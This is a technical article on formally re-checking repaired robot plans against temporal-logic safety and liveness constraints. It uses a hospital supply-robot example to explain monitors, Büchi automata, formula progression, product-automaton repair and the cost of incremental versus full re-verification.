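# Re-checking repaired plans against temporal-logic safety constraints

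## Plans, temporal-logic constraints and approval

Formal verification of a plan is an exact check, normally done by computer, that the plan obeys rules written in a logical language. The rules here concern time and order, such as never entering an area, doing one thing before another, or repeatedly returning to the charging point. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about sequences of events, and apply them to mobile robots, industrial controllers and software agents. Often, a person responsible for the outcome also reviews and approves the plan before it is used.

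During execution, conditions may differ from what the planner assumed, such as when a door stays locked or a tool is missing. The machine executing the plan can often repair it, sometimes by changing only a few steps. But nobody has checked or approved the repaired plan, so somebody has to decide whether it must go back to the person who approved the original or whether a new formal check is enough. If a check is enough, it also matters how much of the original check still applies.

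For example, suppose a hospital robot carries supplies and enters one room per step. Its approved plan is store, corridor, pharmacy, corridor, kitchen, dock. The hospital also has an isolation ward, and after visiting it, the robot must stay out of the kitchen until it has gone through disinfection. This rule doesn't restrict the approved plan, which never enters the ward, but it does apply once a detour leads through the ward, as the next section shows.

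### Plans, models and traces

A plan is a finite sequence of actions, sometimes followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever. Checking a plan requires a model, which is a formal description of the world in which the plan will run. *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces*, by Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas, uses a common kind of model. The model divides the robot's workspace into finitely many regions, marks the regions where the robot may start, and has an arrow from one region to another if some controller can drive the robot from any point in the first to a point in the second. A shared wall is not enough for an arrow, so each arrow depends on assumptions about motors and floors as well as the map.

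A region can also have labels, which are the basic facts that hold while the robot is there. The hospital rule needs the labels *ward*, *kitchen* and *disinfected*. The label *disinfected* holds at any step where the robot is being disinfected. The store, corridor, pharmacy and dock have no labels.

Executing a plan in the model yields a trace, the sequence of label sets that hold at each step. For the approved plan, the trace is ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {kitchen}, ∅. The check uses only this trace. The pharmacy and the corridor both appear in it as ∅, so a rule about the pharmacy would need a new label.

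Temporal logic usually applies to infinite traces, but the robot's errand ends at the dock. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) extend a terminating execution into an infinite one by repeating its final state, so the robot stays docked forever. Planning languages sometimes define their constraints on the finite sequence itself. In PDDL3.0, the language of the 2006 International Planning Competition, an "always" constraint holds if its condition is true in every state, and an "at end" constraint holds if its condition is true in the last state (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*, 2017). The two conventions agree for a condition that must hold in every state. The sections that follow use the repeated final state.

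### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Each formula is true or false at a given step of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step.

| Operator | Name | Holds at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the following step |
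| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or else φ holds forever |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and "φ weak until ψ" means "(φ until ψ) or always φ".

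The hospital rule then reads

G(ward → X(¬kitchen W disinfected))

The formula means that whenever the robot is in the ward, it must stay out of the kitchen from the next step until it is disinfected, or forever if it never is. A disinfection on the same step as the ward visit does not count, because the X operator makes the obligation begin one step later.

The choice of weak until (W) over until (U) matters more. Under U, a robot that visits the ward and then parks at the dock for good would break the rule because it is never disinfected, even though it has endangered nobody's food. Under W, the robot must stay out of the kitchen until it is disinfected, but it doesn't ever have to be disinfected.

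### Safety and liveness

That difference between W and U is an instance of a division that runs through the whole subject. A safety constraint forbids something, and a liveness requirement demands that something eventually happen or keep happening. Alpern and Schneider gave both ideas exact definitions, with a property understood as a set of infinite executions:

- A property is a *safety* property if every execution outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back inside.
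- A property is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies inside it.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2010), call the beginning of a trace a bad prefix if every continuation violates the property. The trace {ward}, ∅, {kitchen} is a bad prefix for the hospital rule because the robot has already made the forbidden visit, and nothing it does afterwards, including disinfection, can change that. Someone watching the execution can therefore raise an alarm at the third step, certain that the rule has been broken.

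By definition, every finite trace has a continuation that meets a liveness requirement, so no finite trace can prove a violation. For example, the requirement that the robot return to the dock again and again is written G F dock, with *dock* as an extra label. After ten thousand steps without docking, the robot may still dock at the next step and regularly from then on. A requirement with a deadline, such as "disinfection within five steps of the ward", is a safety constraint, because by the fifth step the robot has either met the requirement or violated it.

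Many useful rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the hospital rule with U is equivalent to the rule with W together with G(ward → X F disinfected), which requires a disinfection at some time after every ward visit. An observer can detect a breach of the W part as it happens, but checking the second formula requires knowing the whole future.

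A plan is known to be a complete trace, unlike an observed execution, which may continue. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) insist on distinguishing a complete finite trace from a finite observation of ongoing behaviour. They use a three-valued version of LTL that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced for run-time checking. After a finite observation, the verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. In his lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) proves that a verdict of true or false is permanent, and he lists "infinitely often p" among the formulas for which the verdict can stay "?" however long the observation continues.

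Observation alone can never give the verdict "true" for the hospital rule, because the robot could always visit the ward and then the kitchen later. An observer who has watched all six steps of the approved plan must still answer "?". Someone who has the plan knows that the robot then stays at the dock, and can answer yes. Having the plan also helps with checking liveness when the plan contains a loop. If the loop includes the dock, the robot docks infinitely often, and a check can establish that before the first step.

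### From formulas to automata

Engineers automate these checks by turning each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one label set at a time. The automaton for a safety constraint is a monitor. The monitor for the hospital rule has three states and starts in *clean*.

| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| clean | ward | contaminated |
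| clean | anything else | clean |
| contaminated | disinfected, without ward | clean |
| contaminated | kitchen, without disinfected | violated |
| contaminated | anything else | contaminated |
| violated | anything | violated |

For the approved plan, the monitor reads four empty label sets, then {kitchen}, then another empty set. It stays in *clean* throughout, including during the repeated docking afterwards, so the plan satisfies the constraint. The check takes one table lookup per step.

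On the trace {ward}, ∅, {kitchen}, the monitor moves to *contaminated* in the ward, stays in that state through the corridor, and reaches *violated* in the kitchen. The kitchen step has the same label in both runs, but the monitor is in a different state when the robot enters the kitchen. That state summarizes everything in the past that matters to the rule, so the monitor stores only one of three states, however many steps the robot has taken.

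*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a general method for building monitors. The method translates the formula and its negation into automata on infinite traces, converts each into an automaton that accepts the finite traces that can be extended to satisfy the corresponding formula, and then makes both deterministic, so that each trace leads to exactly one state. The verdict is false if no continuation satisfies the formula, and true if none satisfies the negation. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives a procedure that produces the smallest possible deterministic monitors.

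Even the smallest possible monitor can be large. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) reports that the automaton on infinite traces may be exponentially larger than the formula, and the monitor doubly exponentially larger. Kupferman and Vardi avoid the second exponential for the safety formulas that people tend to write. Their automaton has to recognise at least one bad prefix of each violating trace, but not every one, so the alarm may come a little late but always comes. Short rules like the hospital's stay far below these limits.

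Checking liveness constraints requires a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces. It has a starting state, a marked set of accepting states, and transitions that depend on the labels. It accepts an infinite trace if some run over that trace passes through accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for "return to the dock again and again". The automaton enters the accepting state whenever it reads *dock* and the other state whenever it does not. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, including safety constraints, but a monitor is simpler where it applies because, unlike a Büchi automaton, it gives an answer after finitely many steps.

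### The product automaton

Checking a finished plan requires only the automaton and the trace. Finding a plan, or a new one after a failure, requires combining the world model with the specification, the full set of formulas that the plan must satisfy. The standard way to combine them is the product automaton, a graph in which each node pairs a state of the world model with a state of the specification's automaton.

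Guo and colleagues build each node ⟨π, q⟩ from a region π of the model and a state q of the specification's Büchi automaton. An edge leads from ⟨π, q⟩ to ⟨π′, q′⟩ if the robot can move from π to π′ and the automaton can pass from q to q′ on the labels of π′. A node is accepting if q is an accepting state of the automaton. If a monitor replaces the Büchi automaton, a route through the hospital's graph can reach the kitchen as ⟨kitchen, clean⟩, an ordinary stop, or as ⟨kitchen, violated⟩, a failure. No route reaches ⟨kitchen, contaminated⟩, because a clean robot stays clean in the kitchen and a contaminated one breaks the rule on arrival.

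A good plan is then a path in this graph that runs from a starting node to an accepting node, then follows a cycle back to that accepting node. Removing the automaton states from this path leaves a route through the regions that ends in a loop, and the route's trace satisfies the formula by construction. Guo and colleagues find such paths with a nested depth-first search, whose worst-case time grows with the square of the graph's size, multiplied by the number of starting nodes and the number of accepting nodes. The graph can also be very large, because it is the product of the model and an automaton whose size can be exponential in the length of the formula, so anyone repairing a plan would like to avoid repeating this computation.

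To verify a whole system rather than one route, the engineer instead builds the automaton for the negated formula, combines it with the system, and looks for an accepted path. If there is none, every possible behaviour of the system satisfies the formula. In general, this requires searching for bad cycles. For safety formulas, Kupferman and Vardi use a reachability search instead, which checks only whether the system can reach a bad node and returns a finite error trace if it can.

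### Strategies and GR(1) specifications

A plan fixes its moves in advance. If a nurse may or may not close the corridor door, no single sequence of rooms is right for both cases, so the robot needs a strategy, which is a controller that chooses each move in response to what the environment has just done. A plan has one trace in a given model, while a strategy has a trace for every way the environment might behave, and all of them must satisfy the specification.

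Computing a strategy from an arbitrary LTL formula can take doubly exponential time. Much practical work therefore uses a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give its form, which in slightly simplified notation is

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₙ)

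The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains guarantees by the system. On each side, θ is a condition on the initial state, ρ restricts how the variables may change from one step to the next, and the J and K formulas describe situations that must recur infinitely often. The θ and ρ parts therefore express safety, and the GF parts express liveness. Synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy, treats the environment and the system as players in a game and takes time polynomial in the number of game states. That number doubles with every additional yes-or-no variable, so synthesis can still require a lot of computation.

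In a specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees", the guarantees are required only if the assumptions hold. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump in a mine. The guarantees require the pump to be on at the step after high water and off at the step after methane appears, since pumping in methane risks an explosion. A simple strategy meets both guarantees under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both rules, and the proof that the strategy is correct no longer applies. Repairing a strategy after such a failure is a different problem from repairing a route.

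### Verification and approval

Kupferman and Vardi describe formal verification as checking "that a mathematical model of the system meets a formal specification". Anyone who checks the same plan against the same model and formulas gets the same result. If the model's map omits a step in the corridor floor, the plan still passes the check and the robot gets stuck. The usual approach assumes that the workspace is perfectly known and correctly represented, which Guo and colleagues call a critical assumption.

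Approval is a decision, made on a particular date by a person or body with authority over the robot, that it may carry out this plan. The decision rests on whatever the approver considered. The hospital's logistics manager may approve the plan because it passed the formal check, but also because a pharmacist is on duty when the robot arrives, or because the route avoids the visitors' lift. The labels *ward*, *kitchen* and *disinfected* don't record the pharmacist's hours or which lift the robot uses.

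A plan may satisfy every temporal-logic formula and still be refused, and a manager may knowingly approve a plan that breaks a rule, for example in an evacuation. People are also poor at some checks that automata do well. Few approvers would notice, on page four of a long schedule, that a kitchen visit comes before the disinfection it should follow. Whether a passed check can replace a new approval after a small repair is therefore still an open question, and a later section examines the argument.

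### Repairing a plan and planning afresh

A repair is a local change to a plan after part of it has failed. Planning from scratch discards the old plan and solves the new problem from the robot's current position. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) describe both as solving a changed problem subject to constraints inherited from the old plan, which was made for an earlier initial state and goal. Planning from scratch is the case with no inherited constraints. In other cases, the constraints may keep the new plan similar to the old one or preserve commitments that others rely on.

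Their reason for wanting similar plans is directly relevant to re-checking. They informally define the "reverification complexity" of a pair of plans as the effort of comparing the two to see whether the new one can be executed. One reason they give for making such a comparison is the need to explain changes to human supervisors. However, similarity and keeping commitments turned out to be different goals. In experiments on an automated-warehouse problem, a planner that optimised for one measure did not reliably do well on the others. An approver who has arranged a kitchen delivery around the robot's arrival effectively has a commitment, and a repaired plan that differs in only one action may still miss the delivery.

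Similarity between two plans doesn't show whether both satisfy a temporal constraint either, at least on the measures that Talamadupula and colleagues use, which count the actions that appear in one plan but not the other. If each action is "enter this room", the route ward, disinfection room, kitchen contains the same actions as the route ward, kitchen, disinfection room. The difference between them is therefore zero, but the monitor ends in *clean* for the first and *violated* for the second.

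## When checking only the changed steps is enough

Most repairs leave the beginning and end of a plan unchanged. If a fallen trolley blocks the corridor, the planner replaces a step or two, and the robot then rejoins its old route. Whether the unchanged end still satisfies a constraint depends on the monitor's state when the robot rejoins the route, because that state holds everything about the past that can still affect the result.

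### A rule for the kept remainder

Divide the approved plan into a prefix, which the repair keeps, a segment, which it replaces, and a remainder, which it also keeps. The remainder includes the endless repetition of the final state. To check the repaired plan against one safety constraint:

1. Start the monitor in its state at the end of the prefix.
2. Run it over the new segment. If it reaches *violated*, reject the repair.
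3. Compare its state with the one it had in the approved plan after the old segment. If they are the same, accept the repair without reading the remainder.
4. If they differ, run the monitor over the remainder and compare the old and new states at each step. Accept as soon as they agree, and reject if the monitor reaches *violated*. If neither happens before the plan ends, accept.

To prove this, assume for now that the remainder produces the same sequence of label sets, w, in both plans. A monitor is deterministic, so its next state depends only on its current state and the next label set. If the approved and repaired runs begin w in the same state, they are therefore in the same state after every step of w. The approved run never reached *violated*, so the repaired run never does either. The same argument applies from any later step where the two runs are in the same state.

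A violation can still come after the last action when step 4 reaches the end of the plan. For example, a robot that drives from the ward to the dock and parks there without disinfecting violates "disinfection within five steps of the ward" once the five steps run out. The checker therefore has to keep feeding the final label set to the monitor until a monitor state repeats, which takes no more readings than the monitor has states.

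The robot has usually executed the prefix by the time the plan needs repair. The monitor should then start from the state that the observed execution produced, which may differ from the planned one. The proof still holds because it uses only the states at the point of rejoining. When there are several constraints, each has its own monitor, and only the monitors whose states differ at that point need to be run on the remainder.

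### Two detours in the hospital

Suppose the trolley blocks the second corridor step of the approved plan, and another route from the pharmacy to the kitchen runs through the isolation ward. One possible repair goes straight through the ward, and another stops at the disinfection point on the way out.

| Approved plan | Monitor | Ward only | Monitor | Ward and disinfection | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
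| store | clean | store | clean | store | clean |
| corridor | clean | corridor | clean | corridor | clean |
| pharmacy | clean | pharmacy | clean | pharmacy | clean |
| corridor | clean | ward | contaminated | ward | contaminated |
| | | | | disinfection point | clean |
| kitchen | clean | kitchen | violated | kitchen | clean |
| dock | clean | dock | violated | dock | clean |

Entering the ward violates no safety constraint, so a checker that looked only at the replaced step would pass the ward-only repair. The violation happens at an unchanged step in the kitchen. The monitor is in *contaminated* after the new segment but was in *clean* after the old one, so the rule makes the checker continue into the remainder, where it finds the violation at the first step.

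With the disinfection stop, the monitor is back in *clean* when the robot rejoins its route, so the kitchen and dock steps need no new check for this constraint. But the detour makes the plan one step longer. If the hospital also required the robot to reach the kitchen within four moves of leaving the store, the approved plan would take exactly four moves and the repaired plan would take five. A monitor for that deadline counts moves, so its states after the old and new segments differ, and the checker has to continue through the later steps.

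### When the monitor states differ

The remainder is also safe when the two monitor states differ, provided the new state allows every continuation that the old state allowed. Let L(s) be the set of label sequences that the monitor can read from state s without reaching *violated*. If the old state is p and the new state is p′, the condition is L(p) ⊆ L(p′). The approved plan passed, so the remainder's label sequence w is in L(p) and therefore also in L(p′).

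In the hospital monitor, any sequence of steps allowed from *contaminated* is also allowed from *clean*. Suppose an approved plan goes through the ward and then straight to the dock, and a repair avoids the ward. Where the repaired plan rejoins the original, the state is now *clean* instead of *contaminated*, so the remaining steps are still safe and don't need to be checked again. If a repair changes the state from *clean* to *contaminated*, the remaining steps do need to be checked. They may still pass, since a contaminated robot that never enters the kitchen breaks no rule.

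An engineer can compute in advance which pairs of states satisfy the condition. L(p) ⊆ L(p′) fails exactly when some label sequence takes the monitor to *violated* from p′ but not from p. A search over pairs of monitor states finds every pair that fails, and with three states there are only nine pairs to check. The run-time comparison is then one more table look-up.

For some constraints, the old and new runs may never reach the same monitor state again. PDDL3.0's "at most once" constraint, which Marzal and colleagues describe, allows a condition to hold during only one unbroken stretch of the plan. If it applies to being in the ward and a detour uses up the one permitted visit, no later action restores the old monitor state. The checker then has to search the entire rest of the plan for a second visit.

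### The state of the world

The proof relies on the kept actions producing the same label sets as before. The monitor cannot be used to check this, because the actions may depend on facts that do not appear in its constraint.

Bauer and Haslum's definitions in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* make the assumption precise. Each action has a precondition, which must be true for the action to be possible, and an effect, which maps the current state of the world to the next one. A plan is executable if each action's precondition holds in the state that the previous actions produced. So if the old and new segments leave the world in the same state, the kept actions are still executable and produce the same states and labels, by the same step-by-step argument as for the monitor. The two end states can safely differ in facts that no kept action or label depends on.

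Suppose the hospital plan is longer, and after the first kitchen visit it continues with ward, disinfection point, kitchen, dock. The disinfection point has one dose of fluid left, which is enough for the approved plan. The trolley forces the detour through the ward, and the robot uses the dose on the way out. When the robot rejoins its route, the monitor is in *clean*, just as in the approved plan. Later the robot makes its planned ward visit and stops at the empty disinfection point, where the label *disinfected* no longer appears. The monitor therefore stays in *contaminated*, and the second kitchen visit is a violation. A checker that reused the old labels for the rest of the route would have passed this plan.

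If the model makes fluid a precondition of disinfection, the kept action becomes impossible and the plan fails there instead. Comparing world states catches the problem in both versions, but only if the model records the fluid. If the modelled world consists only of regions, a repaired plan that reaches the same node of the product automaton as before also has the same world state and automaton state. A hospital model that has to track fluid, keys or battery charge must include them in the state too.

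The failure that prompted the repair also gives new information about the world. For example, if the kept part of the plan also passes through a corridor that is now blocked, it can no longer be executed, even though it matches the approved plan exactly. The comparison with the approved plan therefore has to use the updated model. For routes, Guo and colleagues prove an exact test based on the moves that are no longer available.

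### Rewriting the formula instead of running a monitor

A checker can also do without a monitor by rewriting the constraint after each step, so that the formula always states what the rest of the plan must satisfy. This is called formula progression. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) developed it for a planner that builds plans forwards and drops a partial plan as soon as the rewritten formula becomes FALSE. The main clauses of their algorithm, for a formula and the current state of the world, are:

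- A formula without temporal operators becomes TRUE or FALSE, depending on the state.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes (φ progressed) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ progressed) ∨ ((φ progressed) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

They prove that a formula holds at a step exactly when the progressed formula holds at the next step.

For the hospital, f is the whole rule and g is ¬kitchen W disinfected. Entering an unlabelled room leaves f unchanged. Entering the ward changes f to g ∧ f, because the robot must now also stay out of the kitchen until disinfection. From g ∧ f, disinfection changes the formula back to f, and entering the kitchen changes it to FALSE. The formulas f, g ∧ f and FALSE correspond to the monitor's states *clean*, *contaminated* and *violated*, respectively.

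As with the earlier rule for repairs, the remainder of the plan does not need re-checking if the formula after the new segment is the same as the formula after the old one. This version also covers liveness requirements, provided the remainder is unchanged, because the theorem holds for every formula in the language. If the formulas differ, it is enough that the old one logically implies the new one, as when the old formula is g ∧ f and the new one is f. Testing such an implication can take a lot of computation, because deciding whether a formula of propositional linear temporal logic is always true is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and every known method for its hardest problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

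Formulas can also grow. If the robot spends two steps in a row in the ward, g ∧ f becomes g ∧ g ∧ f, and each further step adds another copy of g. The simplifications that Bacchus and Kabanza list remove the constants TRUE and FALSE but not repeated parts. Bauer and Haslum note that one progression step can at worst double the formula's length, so without further simplification the computation needed for a step can grow exponentially with the length of the trace.

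Simplification doesn't always keep the formula small. In *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, Roşu and Havelund show that the rewritten formula grows at most exponentially relative to the original in their version, and that some formulas do grow exponentially. An automaton can also be exponentially large, but the engineer builds it only once, before execution, and checking each new step then takes constant time.

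Two formulas may also mean the same thing but look different, as g ∧ f and g ∧ g ∧ f do. A checker that compares them symbol by symbol will then check the rest of the plan when it could have skipped it. This wastes time but never lets a bad plan through. Progression can also be slow to expose a contradiction. Roşu and Havelund give the example of a formula requiring that A both hold and not hold two steps later, which their rewriting reduces to false only after two more events.

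### Plans that end in a loop

A finite plan ends in a loop, because its last state repeats forever. The requirement to keep returning to the dock therefore holds exactly when the robot finishes there. Bauer and Haslum show how to build an ordinary finite automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy a given formula under this reading. The comparison at the point of rejoining therefore works for liveness requirements too, as long as the plan keeps its final step.

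For a patrol that repeats a longer loop, it matters whether the change affects one lap or all of them. If somebody will remove the trolley within the hour, the planner can add the lap with the detour to the prefix and keep the old loop after it, so the rule applies as before. A single lap without docking doesn't affect a requirement to dock infinitely often.

If the repair changes every lap, the remainder of the plan leads back to the start of the loop and then to the changed segment again. For example, a repair might replace the second corridor with the ward in the loop kitchen, corridor, pharmacy, corridor. On the first lap, the robot visits the kitchen while clean and the ward afterwards, which breaks no rule. But it starts the second lap in the kitchen while contaminated. A checker therefore has to keep running the monitor until it starts a lap in the same state as an earlier lap. For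 the hospital monitor, this takes at most three laps.

Liveness constraints need one more test, because a repair can violate them even if the automaton is in the same state when the repaired plan rejoins the original. Suppose a patrol repeats dock, corridor, pharmacy, corridor, and a repair replaces the dock with a parking bay on every lap. The automaton for "return to the dock again and again" is in its non-accepting state after the following corridor step in both plans, but the repaired patrol never docks again.

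The automaton's run has to close into a cycle that contains an accepting state. The new segment needs to supply one only if the kept part of the loop has none. Progression doesn't help here because, as Bacchus and Kabanza acknowledge, it cannot check whether a required event will ever happen.

A Büchi automaton may allow several runs over the same trace. If the old run no longer fits the repaired loop, the automaton may still accept the loop through a different run, so a failed comparison doesn't prove a violation. The checker then has to search the pairs of loop position and automaton state for a cycle through an accepting state. This search is usually small. For example, a loop of 100 steps and an automaton of eight states give 800 pairs.

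### What a full re-check costs

For a fixed plan with known labels, skipping the remainder saves very little time. Checking 10,000 steps against 50 monitors takes 500,000 table look-ups, or half a second even at only a million look-ups a second. If the repair changes five steps and leaves all 50 monitors in the same states as in the original plan, the incremental check takes 250 look-ups for the new segment and 50 comparisons.

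The shortcut can also fail if the world states are compared incorrectly. A full re-check recomputes the preconditions, effects and labels along the whole repaired plan, so it would find the empty disinfection point even if no one had thought to compare fluid levels. For plans of this size, the full check is the better default.

Checking only the changed steps saves more time when the labels take long to compute. Roşu and Havelund note that evaluating a basic fact about a program's state, such as whether a long list is sorted, can take considerable time, and they design their monitors to evaluate such facts in an efficient order. For a robot, checking whether an arm stays clear of a shelf may require a physics simulation. At one second per step, simulating a plan of 10,000 steps takes almost three hours, while simulating five changed steps takes five seconds. But the old labels remain usable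 only if the new segment leaves the arm and its surroundings in a state that gives the same results in later steps. If the arm ends up slightly displaced, someone has to show that the displacement doesn't change the later labels or simulate the remaining steps again.

Branching also adds to the work of checking. A strategy that responds to 20 independent yes-or-no observations can produce more than a million different traces. Instead of listing them all, a checker explores a graph of states that the traces share. That graph can still be very large, and then revisiting only the part that a repair affects saves work. A product automaton built from a detailed map can also be large enough for this to help.

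A plan may leave the order of some steps open. Ten steps that can run in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences, and a constraint about order may hold in some of them and fail in others. Nebel and Backstrom prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* that even one simple case of working out the consequences of partially ordered events is harder than researchers had conjectured. The half-second estimate applies only once the planner has fixed the order.

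### Finding a repair and checking one

Checking a repaired plan is easy largely because somebody has already found it. Finding it may still be hard, even though most of the plan exists. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, examined whether starting from an old plan makes the search easier, using a simple planning language in which actions add and delete facts about the state of the world. They considered "conservative" modification, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible. Stated as a yes-or-no question, the task is to decide whether some plan solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old one.

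Deciding whether enough of the old plan can survive is PSPACE-complete in general, as is deciding whether any plan exists. Modifying a plan is therefore no easier than planning afresh in the worst case. Nebel and Koehler prove that it is harder for some restricted kinds of problem, where deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time but deciding whether enough of the old plan can survive is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. Their result covers the repairs discussed here, which keep the beginning and end of the old plan and put new steps in the middle. It holds even if the starting state is unchanged and the old and new goals differ in a single fact.

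The extra difficulty arises because a conservative planner must find a solution that contains enough of the old plan, while a planner starting from scratch can return any solution. Nebel and Koehler show that finding the largest reusable part of the old plan is PSPACE-hard, so a conservative planner cannot quickly find that part and then fill the gaps.

*On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, a later analysis, argues that adapting an old plan usually doesn't require minimal change, though minimal change is reasonable in some cases, such as when dropping scheduled actions costs extra. This limits how widely Nebel and Koehler's results about conservative modification apply in practice, but they also prove a result that doesn't depend on minimal change. If planning for some class of problems is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, so is producing a new plan with the help of an old one whose goal differs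 in one fact, even when the planner may discard any amount of the old plan.

These are worst-case results, and reuse can still save time. Nebel and Koehler mention manufacturing, where similar product designs lead to similar process plans and reuse brings significant gains. A hospital robot that needs to get around one trolley will probably also find a detour faster than a whole new route.

None of these theorems makes checking harder. The checker applies the repaired plan's actions one at a time, tests each precondition and passes the labels to the monitors, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length. The plan can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, which is why Nebel and Koehler measure difficulty by the size of the problem. The check is the same however long the planner searched, and whether it used an exact method, a rule of thumb or a technician's suggestion.

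Saving effort on checking is therefore a poor reason to insist on minimal repairs. A better reason is that other people may have arranged their work around the old steps. Nebel and Koehler likewise recommend conservative modification only where keeping as many steps as possible is crucial, and accept that planning will then take more effort.

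## Repairing a robot's route and re-checking it

For a robot that moves between regions, a planner can search the product automaton for a repair. Every path that reaches an accepting node and then loops back to it satisfies the specification, so the search that finds the new route also checks it. Guo and colleagues developed this method for a robot that discovers errors in its map while driving. The method updates only the model and keeps the specification fixed.

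### Updating the graph

The robot starts with a preliminary map and gathers new information each time it reaches a region. It may learn that a move is possible, that a move is impossible, or that a region's labels differ from those on the map. This information changes the edges of the product automaton but not its nodes. In the table, π and π′ are regions, and q and q′ are automaton states.

| News | Edges to add | Edges to delete |
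|---|---|---|
| The robot can move from π to π′ | ⟨π, q⟩ to ⟨π′, q′⟩, wherever the automaton can pass from q to q′ on the labels of π′ | none |
| The robot cannot move from π to π′ | none | every edge from a node of π to a node of π′ |
| Region π′ has the labels b | for each π with a move to π′: ⟨π, q⟩ to ⟨π′, q′⟩, wherever the automaton can pass from q to q′ on b | for each π with a move to π′: ⟨π, q⟩ to ⟨π′, q′⟩, wherever the automaton cannot pass from q to q′ on b |

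If a trolley in the hospital stops the robot from driving out of the pharmacy into the corridor, the graph loses every edge from a pharmacy node to a corridor node. Changing a label redirects edges instead of removing them. For example, if the hospital extends the isolation ward into a side room off the corridor, the edge from ⟨corridor, clean⟩ to ⟨side room, clean⟩ now leads to ⟨side room, contaminated⟩.

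Guo and colleagues update the graph in place because rebuilding such a large graph every time new information arrives would take a lot of computation. The planner can also avoid building the whole graph by computing a node's edges only when the search visits that node.

Building the graph on demand matters even more when the robot also moves objects. In *Reactive Task and Motion Planning under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Li, Park and colleagues (2021) studied a robot arm that sorts objects while a person moves them around. Their model has one state for every way of distributing the objects over the regions, so ten objects and five regions already give almost ten million states, before taking the product with the automaton. Their planner builds only the part of the graph that the search reaches and keeps a table of the arm movements it has already evaluated.

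### The removed-edge theorem

Guo and colleagues prove that the old accepting path remains accepting after an update if and only if the update deleted none of its edges. The update doesn't change which nodes are starting or accepting, so only a missing edge can invalidate the path. The planner can test this with one look-up for each edge of the path, however large the map is.

A newly discovered move therefore never invalidates a plan, though it may allow a shorter one. Obstacles and walls that the path doesn't meet don't affect it either. A new label on the path matters only if it changes how the automaton behaves.

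The theorem is exact for paths in the product automaton, but a route through the regions can remain safe even when its path in the automaton is broken. Suppose a plan leads from the corridor through the side room to the dock. Once the side room belongs to the ward, the path through ⟨side room, clean⟩ is broken. The route is still safe, because it now follows ⟨side room, contaminated⟩ and ⟨dock, contaminated⟩ and never enters the kitchen. The planner should run the monitor over the old route with the new labels before starting a repair, because repairing at once may send the robot on a needless detour.

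The theorem also depends on when the robot receives new information. Guo and colleagues assume that the robot learns that a move is impossible before it would first make that move, and learns a region's true labels before first entering the region. If the robot learns only after crossing the side room that the room was part of the ward, its recorded monitor state has been wrong since it entered. Repairing the route from the broken edge is then no use, because the robot has already passed that edge. The planner has to run the monitor over the corrected history and plan from the resulting state.

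The second assumption is that the workspace is static, so the robot's information about each move and each label changes at most once, when it learns the truth. Together, the two assumptions imply that later information cannot invalidate a patrol once the robot has completed a full lap, because it has then used every move and entered every region in its loop. A trolley that falls over on the fiftieth lap violates the static assumption. The planner can still delete the blocked edges and search for a detour, but the robot may drive into the trolley before learning of it, and the detour may avoid a corridor that somebody has since cleared.

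### Bridging a break

If the path does contain deleted edges, the planner repairs it as follows:

1. Pick a deleted edge on the path, leading from a node x to a node y.
2. If the edge lies in the prefix, which the robot follows only once, search the updated graph from x for any node that comes after the break in the prefix. Insert the path found, the bridge, between x and that node.
3. If the edge lies in the loop, do the same with the nodes that come after the break in the loop. An edge that occurs in both parts needs both repairs.
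4. If no bridge exists, search from x for another accepting node and a cycle through it. Keep the route as far as x and replace everything after it.
5. Repeat until the path contains no deleted edge.

The repaired loop still starts and ends at the old accepting node. This rules out the failure described in the previous section, where a patrol replaced the dock with a parking bay and never docked again. If the robot can no longer reach the dock, no bridge leads back to the accepting node, and the planner moves on to the wider search in step 4.

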